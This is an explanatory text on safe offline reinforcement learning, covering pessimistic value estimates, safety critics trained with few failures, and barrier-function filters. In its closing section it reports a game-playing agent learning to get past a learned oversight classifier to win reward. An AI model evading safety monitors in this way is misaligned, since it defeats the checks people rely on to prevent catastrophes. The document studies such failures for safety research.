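Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, applies downward pressure to the estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual squared error:

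$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\pi$ is the policy the learner is evaluating, $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the fraction of visits to $s$ in the dataset where action $a$ was taken, and $y$ is the ordinary target. The first term lowers the estimates for actions the policy favors, the second raises them for actions in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

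For a single-step task with a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate for each recorded action:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose careful operators stayed at position 7 on 90 percent of their visits and stepped back on 10 percent. The learner evaluates a policy that chooses each action half the time, with $\alpha = 1$ and the rewards of case A. Its estimate for staying is 7.44, slightly above the true 7, and its estimate for stepping back is 2, far below the true 6. The policy's estimated average value is therefore 4.72, below the true average of 6.5.

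Kumar and colleagues prove that the learner's estimates give a lower bound on the policy's expected value at states in the data. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, as the estimate for staying is in this example. If the learner drops the second term, its estimate for every action at those states falls below the true value, but the bound is looser. Both bounds require $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required value shrinks as the data grow. Neither bound applies to states outside the data.

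The theorem doesn't cover blocked actions, even at recorded states. To simplify the proofs, Kumar and colleagues assume that the records contain every action at every recorded state, but a blocker keeps some actions out of the records. A true lower bound on the value of entering 8 would have to be −100 or less, and the learner couldn't get that number from the records.

The estimate for a blocked action therefore depends on how the loss behaves in training. In a table, the first term keeps lowering the entry for any unrecorded action to which the policy gives some probability, and no data term raises it, so the entry falls without limit. The version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues recommend for practice replaces the first term with $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The downward pressure on an action is then $\alpha$ times its softmax probability under the current estimates. Once an unseen action's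 estimate is 5 points below that of a single recorded alternative, the pressure is less than 1 percent of $\alpha$. In a network, updates for other states and actions can then raise the estimate again, until the two effects balance.

In the single-step example, the policy's average value is 1.78 too low. This gap equals the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the policy and the operators' behavior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the gap in CQL's values with this divergence when there is no approximation error. The divergence depends only on how often the policy and the operators choose each action. A dose that physicians avoided because it kills therefore gets the same reduction as an equally rare dose that they avoided because it was out of fashion. In the same paper's experiments,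 CQL's scores on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behavior in the data rose.

### Counting visits and comparing networks

Another approach is to subtract a penalty that shrinks with experience. PEVI, a tabular algorithm for tasks of fixed length, works backwards from the last step and estimates each recorded pair as

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \text{average recorded target} - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

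where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 2 after one visit and 0.2 after a hundred. The formula is undefined for a pair with no visits, so PEVI assigns it the lowest possible value, $V_{\min}$. For a barred region this assignment does all the work, and the engineer has to choose $V_{\min}$. Counting also presupposes that states recur, which exact sensor readings from a robot almost never do.

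Disagreement between networks can replace counts as a measure of unfamiliarity if the networks disagree more where data are missing. BCQ trains two value networks, and its target uses $\lambda$ times the lower estimate plus $1-\lambda$ times the higher. If the networks value a next action at 2 and 8, and $\lambda$ is 0.75, the target uses 3.5. Fujimoto and colleagues intend this weighting to penalize unfamiliar states, because the two estimates should vary more there.

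But networks that share their data and architecture can also share their errors. In case A, the idealized network that Xu and colleagues analyzed reproduces the straight line exactly, so every member of an ensemble would value position 8 at 8, and the minimum over a hundred of them would still be 8. If the networks instead revert to the average of their training labels, they all predict 3.5. Disagreement between the networks reveals only the part of the extrapolation that varies with the random seed, and on the line the whole error comes from the data and architecture they share.

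### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the learner subtracts $\beta$ for each step beyond the data. Under linear extrapolation in case A, it values moving to position 8 at $8 - \beta$ and staying where it is at 7, so it stays only if $\beta$ is greater than 1, the slope of the reward. With $\beta = 2$, moving is worth 6 and the learner stays. If the reward is $3x$, moving is worth $24 - 2 = 22$ and staying is worth 21, so the learner enters position 8.

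| Estimates and rewards | Best permitted estimate | Estimate for 8 with β = 2 | What the learner does | β needed to stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation, reward $x$ | 7 | 6 | stays at 7 | above 1 |
| Linear extrapolation, reward $3x$ | 21 | 22 | enters 8 | above 3 |
| Linear extrapolation, reward $7-x$ | 1 | −3 | steps back to 6 | none |
| Reversion to the average, reward $x$ | 7 | 1.5 | stays at 7 | none |
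| Reversion to the average, reward $7-x$ | 1 | 1.5 | enters 8 | above 2.5 |
| Table that starts at zero, reward $x-10$ | −3 | −2 | enters 8 | above 3 |

Multiplying every reward by 3 doesn't change the best policy, but it can make a fixed penalty too small, so a fixed penalty fails the reward-scale test. In general, $\beta$ has to exceed the difference between the unpenalized estimate for 8 and the value of the best permitted option. The engineer can measure the permitted values, but the estimate for 8 depends on how the network generalizes from them.

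A penalty defined relative to the permitted values avoids this problem. If $V_{\min}$ is lower than any value the records could yield, PEVI stays out in every row of the table. The ranking loss of Gulcehre and colleagues compares the two estimates directly, so it lowers the estimate for 8 until it is below those for the recorded actions, however steep the reward.

### Learning to hop from the wrong rewards

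If pessimism is strong enough, the rewards in the data may hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training offline learners on data whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. In the Hopper task, the robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and an episode ends early if the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The researchers also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell.

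Their main algorithm was ATAC, which evaluates a policy using value estimates that are unfavorable to it but still roughly consistent with the data. The results below are for a dataset of moderate quality, averaged over ten random seeds with 50 episodes each. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and recordings of an expert score 108.5.

| Source of behavior | Score | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
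| The recordings themselves | 44.3 | 457 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, true rewards, falls deleted | 88.1 | 840 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, negated rewards | 91.5 | 998 |

Agents that were given no reward, or a penalty, for staying upright stayed up longer than agents trained with the true rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the recordings. When an episode ended in a fall, its recording is shorter, and after the deletion the data no longer shows what followed its last recorded state. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to states where the data runs out, so it prefers behavior that continues for a long time in the recordings, which in Hopper means hopping well.

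Deleting the falls from the data makes a large difference. On data from a robot acting randomly, whose episodes lasted 22 steps on average, ATAC with true rewards kept the robot up for 79 steps. With the falls deleted, it kept the robot up for 567 steps with true rewards and 959 with negated rewards. The negated rewards were wrong, but deleting the falls required correct knowledge of which transitions were falls.

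Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on locomotion, manipulation and safety tasks. Agents trained with wrong rewards did well on many datasets, though far from all. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. On a mixture of moderate and expert recordings, the algorithm ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards but only 41 to 46 with wrong ones, below the recordings' average of 64.4. Rewards also mattered more when the data was diverse, because agents could then stay within the recorded behavior in many ways, some of them poor.

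CQL did much worse. On a moderate dataset for a two-legged walker, its episodes lasted 991 steps with true rewards but only 87 to 322 with wrong ones. The wrong rewards may not be the cause, though, since episodes lasted only 130 steps with true rewards once the falls were deleted from the dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that removing the ends of episodes destabilized CQL's training.

Li and colleagues also used the true rewards to tune the pessimism. For each dataset and each kind of wrong reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score, which an engineer with only wrong rewards could not have done. On the moderate Hopper data, the coefficient they chose for ATAC was 100 for zero rewards and 1 for negated ones.

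Some results also failed to replicate with new random seeds. On one Hopper dataset with random rewards, PSPI, a related pessimistic algorithm, averaged 925 steps over the two seeds used for tuning but 546 over ten new seeds.

### Why the learner avoids the lava

A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key on a five-by-five grid, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is +1 for reaching the key, -1 for touching lava, and -0.01 for every other action. The agent can stay at the key. Of the 500 recorded episodes, 100 follow one optimal route and 400 follow another route into the lava, where the recording stops.

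An agent that copies the most common recorded action walks into the lava and earns −1.19. PEVI reaches the key and earns the optimal return of 0.92, whether its rewards are true, zero, random or negated. The records contain no action taken from the lava, so PEVI gives every action there the value $V_{\min}$. Working backwards, it also gives low values to the steps that lead to the lava. Episodes at the key run the full 20 steps and never incur this penalty.

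The agent thus avoids the lava because the recording stops there, although the agent could walk through it. If the 400 episodes had continued across the lava to step 20, both routes would have remained in the data and the agent would have chosen between them based on the recorded rewards. Negating those rewards could then have sent the agent into the lava.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues generalize the example with a proposition about the data support. Let $\tilde r$ be the recorded reward, right or wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for a pair outside the support and 0 for a pair inside it. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

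$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le 0,$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ leaves the support. The learner behaves as though it had an explicit constraint to stay within the data, although nobody wrote one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The data cover an optimal policy. More exactly, the ratio between how often that policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data has a finite limit. The best policy under the constraint must satisfy the same condition.
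- The recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- Relaxing the constraint to $V_c^\pi \le \delta$ lets a policy gain at most $\kappa(\delta)$ in recorded reward. This gain never exceeds some number $K$, and it shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.
- The algorithm performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if pairs outside the data carry rewards as low as $-(K/\delta + 2)$.

With high probability, the learned policy's $V_c$ is then at most $\delta + \kappa(\delta)$, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The proof uses a reward function that matches the data inside the support and gives a large penalty outside it. Because this reward function is consistent with the data, a pessimistic algorithm must also do well under it, so its policy can't leave the support often.

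The penalty for leaving the data has to exceed what the learner could gain by leaving, just as $\beta$ had to exceed the slope on the line. It can be very large. If $K$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the algorithm has to allow for rewards of −1,002 outside the data, although no recorded reward is below −1. Li and colleagues show that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can be pessimistic enough, but they don't analyze CQL, and they ignore the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

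The first assumption, that the data cover the optimal policy, is a strong one when a region is barred. The environments $M_1$ and $M_2$ differ only in whether the barred region is fatal or full of reward, and a pessimistic learner avoids the region in both. In $M_2$ the optimal policy enters the region, so the data do not cover that policy and the assumption is false. The proposition is therefore still subject to the underdetermination argument, because an engineer who relies on it has to assume that nothing worth having lies outside the data.

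### Safe novelty and recorded hazards

Pessimism makes avoidance less dependent on correct rewards. It also lets a learner behave well without examples of failure, which Li and colleagues point out can be unethical to collect, for instance when doing so means harming patients. But a pessimistic learner also avoids harmless options that nobody recorded. On the line, it stays at 7 even if 8 is worth +100.

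Pessimism does not lower the value of hazards that appear in the data. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the Hopper data because their theory requires it. The end of an episode acts like a state the robot never leaves, so if the data included falls, a robot that fell would count as staying within the data, and pessimism would not deter the learner from falling.

One study tested whether agents trained only on safe data behave safely. It used 16 datasets from simulated tasks in which a point or a car presses buttons, pushes objects, circles an area or drives to a goal, and incurs a cost for entering unsafe states. The researchers deleted every transition with a cost, trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest, and measured the costs the agents then incurred. This is close to training agents behind a perfect silent blocker and then removing it.

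ATAC kept its cumulative cost within the limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialized algorithm for each dataset, trained with the costs included, did so on 7. Deleting the unsafe data was about as effective as labeling it with costs. But the limit allowed a total cost of 34.29, so an agent could meet it and still enter unsafe states. On the car-circling tasks, ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit. Li and colleagues also chose the settings based on their measured results, and they call the findings preliminary.

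The theorem guarantees good performance, as well as staying within the data, only if policies that stay within the data also do well under the true reward. Li and colleagues call this a positive bias in the data. They caution that data can have the opposite bias, in which case even correct rewards would not produce the right behavior.

This could happen in the lava grid. Suppose the operators stop recording as soon as the agent reaches the key, without marking this as a success, but let the lava episodes run to step 20. The route to the key then leads to $V_{\min}$, so PEVI takes the route through the lava even with the true rewards.

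Recording conventions can matter this much in practice. In the manipulation benchmark that Li and colleagues used, successful and failed episodes originally had the same length, and the data generally had no positive bias. They therefore changed the environment to end an episode at the goal and mark it as final. They also warn that a learner can inherit social biases from its data in the same way, and that relabeling the rewards would not easily remove them.

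### Unfamiliar states

Most pessimistic losses lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions in familiar states. The CQL loss averages only over states in the data because, as Kumar and colleagues note, training never evaluates the network on any others. They acknowledge that the policy may still encounter unfamiliar states once deployed.

Suppose a gust of wind pushes the learner from 7 to 8, and it has a moment to step back. The CQL loss has lowered the learner's estimate for stepping right from 7, but it has no term for stepping right from 8, and in case A the records from 0 to 6 all favor stepping right. BCQ's generative model has a similar problem, since it has to produce actions for a state with no recorded actions. A newer method in the same family, which Kim and Lee proposed in 2026, trains its generative model to separate recorded actions from artificial ones at right angles to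 them. This sharpens the contrast between actions but doesn't help the learner choose one at 8.

*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) gives the learner some training in how to return from unfamiliar states to recorded ones. The method adds small random noise to recorded states and trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. For each noisy state, the model predicts which action would lead to the next state in the original record. The loss then raises the value of that action and lowers the value of the action the policy would have chosen.

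On one varied Hopper dataset, their method scored 101.2, compared with 48.6 for CQL. Part of the margin may be due to a low baseline score, because CQL scored 79.7 on a Hopper dataset of the same type in Li and colleagues' experiments. Small noise also covers only states close to the data. It might help a learner that drifts slightly past 7, but the inverse model's output at 9 would be an extrapolation.

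### When an offline learner goes online

Engineers often train an agent offline and then fine-tune it by letting it improve through experience. Li and colleagues suggest that the caution of offline learners could be especially useful in this combination. But fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the agent tries things the data do not contain. If the penalty depends only on unfamiliarity, engineers cannot relax it for safe novelties without also relaxing it for dangerous ones.

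The effect of a pessimistic penalty just large enough to work offline fades quickly if the engineer drops the penalty when fine-tuning starts. In case A with $\beta = 2$, the learner's estimate for position 8 begins at 6, while linear extrapolation without the penalty would give 8. If each round of training on permitted positions closes 0.1 percent of the remaining gap, as in the earlier calculation for a boundary penalty, the estimate passes 7 after about 690 rounds, compared with about 4,700 for the boundary penalty of −100.

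The learner would then correct its error as online learners usually do, by trying the action it overrates. If that action is entering 8, the learner would have to experience the catastrophe to correct the error.

Keeping the penalty prevents this drift, and a count-based penalty can strengthen the avoidance, because the penalties on permitted positions shrink as the agent revisits them. The value estimates for those positions then rise, while the estimate for 8 stays at $V_{\min}$. But many online agents also explore by acting at random. An agent that acts randomly on 1 percent of its steps, choosing evenly among three actions, tries to enter 8 about once in 300 visits to 7, regardless of its estimates.

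A blocker can stop those attempts, but the way the system logs them may undo the pessimism. The naive scheme records the proposal to enter 8 together with the harmless result of staying at 7, so the blocked action is no longer unfamiliar. Its estimate was $V_{\min}$ before the first attempt, but after 100 refused attempts it is 6.8, because a count penalty with $\beta = 2$ subtracts only 0.2 from 7. If the system records the executed action instead, the count for entering 8 stays at zero and the estimate stays at $V_{\min}$.

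## Safety critics: learning to predict failure with few or no failures

A pessimistic value estimate combines an action's expected reward with its unfamiliarity, so a low estimate may mean that the action brings little reward or that it is unfamiliar. Many engineers estimate danger separately by training a second function, a safety critic, to predict the probability that an action leads to failure. They block any action whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold, and the learner pursues reward among the remaining actions. But the critic needs some source of information about failure, and a learner kept out of the dangerous states produces no examples of it.

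### The recursion and its trivial solution

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic by a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $a'$ is the action the policy takes next, and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is a discount factor. The estimate is 1 for a failure, and for any other state-action pair it is the discounted estimate of the next pair.

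On the line of eleven positions, suppose that reaching 8 counts as a failure, that $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, and that the policy always steps right. The critic's estimate for stepping right is then 0.9 from 7, 0.81 from 6, and 0.73 from 5. If the policy instead turns back at 7 and stays away from 8, the estimate for stepping right from 6 is zero. The estimate therefore depends on the policy assumed to choose the later steps.

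Now suppose a blocker has kept every failure out of the data. $I(s)$ is zero for every recorded state, so the recursion shrinks to

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right].$$

A critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies this equation exactly, so its training error is zero on every transition. For a tabular critic whose data include every next state-action pair, this is also the only solution when $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is below 1. The largest entry can be at most $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ times itself, so it cannot be positive, and the same argument applied to the smallest entry rules out negative values. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, a critic that starts at 0.5 everywhere falls below 0.003 after 50 rounds of updates. If $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, any constant fits, so a critic that puts the risk of every action at 50 percent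 also has zero training error.

The table's entry for the blocked step into 8 keeps its initial value, as in ordinary Q-learning. A network does worse because all its labels are zero. Continuing the trend from the permitted positions gives zero at position 8, and so does reverting to the average label. These two extrapolation rules gave different values for 8 earlier, but here both predict that it is safe. An ensemble of such networks would also predict zero throughout, so disagreement among them could not serve as a warning.

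The recursion contains no rewards, so shifting the rewards or reversing the incentive doesn't change the critic. This helps when the critic is right, because a filter built on it automatically passes two of the tests for robust avoidance. Here the critic is wrong, so it is wrong under every reward. Improving it requires real failures, labels that stand in for them, or an assumption built into its training.

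### Failures from a safer setting

Srinivasan and colleagues first let the agent fail where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot. During this pretraining, the agent explores widely and the critic learns from the agent's failures. The agent then moves to a harder task, where the critic rejects any proposed action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

A safety critic's risk estimates depend on how it assumes the agent will behave after the current step. Early in training the agent acts recklessly, so a critic trained on all its experience would rate even a cautious step as dangerous, because reckless steps tended to follow it. One method therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the critic has already screened the agent's actions. To keep those episodes informative, the method favors actions whose estimated risk is just below the rejection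 threshold, where a mistake about the boundary is most likely to show up.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot was pretrained at 0.3 meters per second and then learned to run at 0.4. With a safety critic, it fell in about 5 percent of episodes while learning the faster gait. An agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic had a fall rate of 1 percent. When the task was to rotate a cube in a robotic hand, the critic reduced drops but made the agent overcautious, and the unconstrained agent performed better.

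Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the failure probability stays below the threshold, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent meets later. This assumption is less plausible if the robot runs faster than it did in pretraining, and it is false if the agent meets a hazard that was absent from the safer setting. The researchers list querying the critic on states and actions outside its data as a problem for future work.

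An engineer can also stage the failures. For *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues placed a simulated agent at various points in a maze and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm lifts one block from among others, they guided the arm to the block and then added random noise to its movements, which made it likely to topple a block. The critic trained on data from these staged failures before the agent began its task. When the critic's estimate of a proposed action's risk was too high, a separate recovery policy took over and steered towards lower risk.

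On the block task, skipping the pretraining made results much worse, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining had a far smaller effect. A thousand recorded transitions were enough for good performance. This is encouraging for settings where a few failures can be caused under controlled conditions, although toppling a block is a simple kind of failure. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to return the agent to safety.

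The agent's own policy learns nothing from these alarms, so the critic and recovery policy have to stay on. When the recovery policy steps in, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the result of its action as if the agent's proposed action had produced it, which is the naive scheme again. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed the task.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic on the falls of simulated four-legged robots. The critic predicts whether a robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. They kept unsafe examples in a separate buffer and drew a fixed share of every batch from it, as Lipton and colleagues did for their fear model. They also trained several critics and gave more weight to the lowest predictions. If five critics predict a chance of staying up of 0.99,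 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, averaging the lowest two gives 0.65, while a plain average gives 0.84.

When the researchers added noise to the robots' actions, pushed them or changed the terrain, robots with this critic succeeded substantially more often than robots trained only on varied conditions, and more often than robots with a filter that looked one step ahead. Predicting further ahead caught more slow-developing falls, but it made the critic harder to train and could make it overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. The critic had learned from many simulated falls, so it was predicting familiar failures under new disturbances, which is easier than predicting a kind of failure that never occurred in training.

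### Written rules and graded warnings

A safety critic can learn from labels instead of failures if someone knows which actions are wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues start from written rules that give the probability that a single step is safe. Their agent drives through a grid city and chooses among multi-step maneuvers, such as continuing to the next intersection. The critic estimates the expected product of the one-step safety probabilities over the maneuver.

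A forbidden step has a safety probability of zero, so the product is zero wherever the step would have led. A blocker could therefore supply this training target without allowing the step, much as it supplies a boundary penalty. On the larger of two maps, learning the critic alongside the policy cut violations by 87 percent compared with an agent that chose among the same maneuvers without a shield. Pretraining the critic brought violations close to zero. Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise, so the experiment tests how well the critic predicts future violations of known rules.

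A graded harm score can help even when the data contain no forbidden steps. Suppose the learner on the line records its position minus 7.5 as the score, with any positive score counting as unsafe. Every permitted position has a negative score, but the scores rise steadily with position. A network that continues this trend gives position 8 a score of 0.5, which blocks entry, while one that reverts to the average gives it −4, which allows entry. A graded score can therefore keep a network that continues the trend from learning the trivial solution, provided that an engineer knows roughly where the danger begins.

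### Overestimating risk on purpose

If the critic has too few failures to learn from, its designers can build in suspicion. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, take the conservative Q-learning loss and reverse the sign of its extra terms, so that training pushes estimated risk up instead of pushing estimated value down:

$$\min_{Q_C}\; \alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

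The first term raises the estimate for actions that the current policy $\pi$ favors, the second lowers it for actions in the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the target from the safety recursion. For a one-step task with a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is again the action's share of the records. If the data contain no failures, $y$ is zero and the second part is all that remains. The table below applies the formula at position 7 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, and with their cap of 1 on the estimates.

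| Action at 7 | Share of the records | Share under the policy | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 90% | 45% | −0.25 | 0 |
| Step back to 6 | 10% | 45% | 1.75, capped at 1 | 0 |
| Enter 8 | 0% | 10% | rises to the cap of 1 | 1 |

The critic learns from records of careful operators that contain no failures, so its estimate measures how much more often the policy takes an action than the operators did. It blocks the fatal step without having seen a failure, which an ordinary safety critic cannot do. It also blocks the learner from retreating, because the operators seldom stepped back.

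The estimates for executed actions become more accurate with experience, because the recorded data come to resemble the policy's behavior. A refused action never enters the records, so if the estimates are stored in a table, nothing lowers that action's estimate and the agent keeps refusing it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if the overestimate is too large, the agent rejects every action and stops. Their agent therefore draws at most 100 candidate actions, and if none has an estimated risk below the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

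Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, an arm pushing a block without toppling it, and a walking robot. It cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. A critic that relied on disagreement within an ensemble also got failures close to zero eventually, but took longer. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agents failed quite often early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. They say that an agent with only a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times to learn.

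They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but it offers little reassurance at the settings they used. One term in the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far an update can move the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy can cause in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the only value of $\epsilon_C$ that they can guarantee in advance, which is 2, the term comes to about 2,800. Overestimating the risk reduces the bound, but the average overestimate would have to be about 28 to cancel this term, and the estimates cannot exceed 1. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

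In one of those experiments, the researchers gave the car agent 1,000 transitions before training, each labeled by whether the car was inside a trap. Every method then had fewer failures, especially the conservative critic. This may be the more useful result for regions the agent must never enter, because an engineer who knows where the traps are can label them without sending the car in.

### Treating anything unlike the safe data as unsafe

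Other designers drop the attempt to estimate risk and ask only whether a state resembles the safe data. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) does this with a barrier function $B$, which is positive on the states the designer wants to stay in. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping

$$B(s') \ge \alpha B(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a state where $B$ is 1 may lead only to states where $B$ is at least 0.9, so the system can approach the edge of the set gradually but not cross it. Here the set is the training distribution, and the network learns its shape from the data without failure labels.

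For this to work, every state in the set must offer some action that keeps the system inside the set. A fast car close to a wall may have no such action, even if its position looks familiar. The paper acknowledges that it cannot guarantee this property, so its filter does not provably keep the system near its data. It tests the filter on robot navigation from overhead images and on driving from a forward view, running 20 short simulations of each, and calls the results a promising first step.

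The same idea can be applied by penalizing high value estimates instead of using a filter. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, consider an agent that observes rewards and has recordings of experts behaving safely, but doesn't know which rules the experts followed. A classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. If a state probably doesn't belong, the method finds the nearest demonstrated state and uses the estimated value of the expert's action there as a ceiling on the agent's estimate. If the ceiling is 7 and the agent's estimate is 8, the loss penalizes the excess of 1. This term doesn't penalize an estimate of 5, although the agent also receives a negative reward for being in an undemonstrated state.

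The ceiling depends on nearby permitted values, so steeper rewards raise it too and cannot outweigh it as they can a fixed penalty. Unlike conservative Q-learning, the method also gives the agent a reason to return from unfamiliar states, because ordinary rewards resume once it is back among demonstrated ones. But Papadopoulos and Vouros train the agent partly on its own excursions, so it learns to recover from undemonstrated states by entering them, which it could not do if those states were barred. Their proof that values outside the demonstrations stay below those inside also requires the classifier to give a plain yes or no. In practice it gives probabilities, and the inequality may fail.

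Both methods refuse harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, as pessimism does, and they depend on a network to recognize what is unfamiliar.

### Judging actions the safe policy never takes

A critic can have plenty of failures in its data and still lack data on the actions it will have to judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem in filters for robots that act from camera images. In the test task, a robot must lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. The critic estimates how close the robot will come to a spill if it takes a given action and then behaves as safely as it can.

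Engineers usually train such a critic together with a safety policy, which tries to stay as far from failure as possible, and the critic learns from that policy's actions. A policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag. But at deployment the filter has to judge actions close to those of the task policy, which grasps, drags and lifts. On the line, this would be like training a critic on a policy that always steps back from 7, then using the critic to judge the action of entering 8. Its estimate would be an extrapolation, even if it had learned from other data that 8 was deadly.

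Nakamura and colleagues propose drawing half of the critic's training episodes from the task policy and half from the safety policy. They tested this on a robot arm performing a fixed diagonal lift, which always spilled the candy without the safety filter. When the critic was trained only on the safety policy's episodes, the filtered robot moved erratically and spilled in 20 percent of trials. With the mixed data, it moved more smoothly and spilled less often. The researchers plot ten trajectories per method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

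They also report that their complete method raised the rate of safe, completed lifts from 38 to 80 percent over 60 trials. This larger gain doesn't measure the effect of mixing, because both filters used the same critic. The lower-scoring filter handed control to the safety policy whenever the critic scored the proposed action as unsafe, and the robot then often stalled. The new filter searched for an acceptable action close to the proposed one. To make this search possible, the researchers had also smoothed the critic's underlying danger score, which otherwise jumped so abruptly at the edge of failure that it couldn't be used to rank actions short of failure.

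*FAITH* (2026), by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, trains a safety filter for a humanoid robot. Most of the training data come from the task policy, but the critic's targets use the actions of a backup policy that minimizes harm. The researchers therefore let the backup policy control the robot for part of some episodes, which gives the critic actual results for those actions. They also keep old unsafe transitions in a large buffer. While walking near a protected area, the simulated robot had a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the return it earned without a filter. The researchers describe the critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

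### The Road Runner blocker

A critic that performs well on its training data may still fail when a learner can gain reward from its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found this in Road Runner, an Atari game in which a coyote chases the player's bird. They counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. As in Pong, a classifier took over the blocking from a human, this time after training on 20,000 frames.

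In Road Runner, an agent can score more by letting its bird die at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. Reinforcement learners were already known to find this trick, and the classifier stopped the usual version of it. The death rate stayed low for a long time, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier presumably failed to recognize the danger because the bird looks different in that position.

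The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training frames, then retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, so bad labels were part of the problem. But at the lower rate, another 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.
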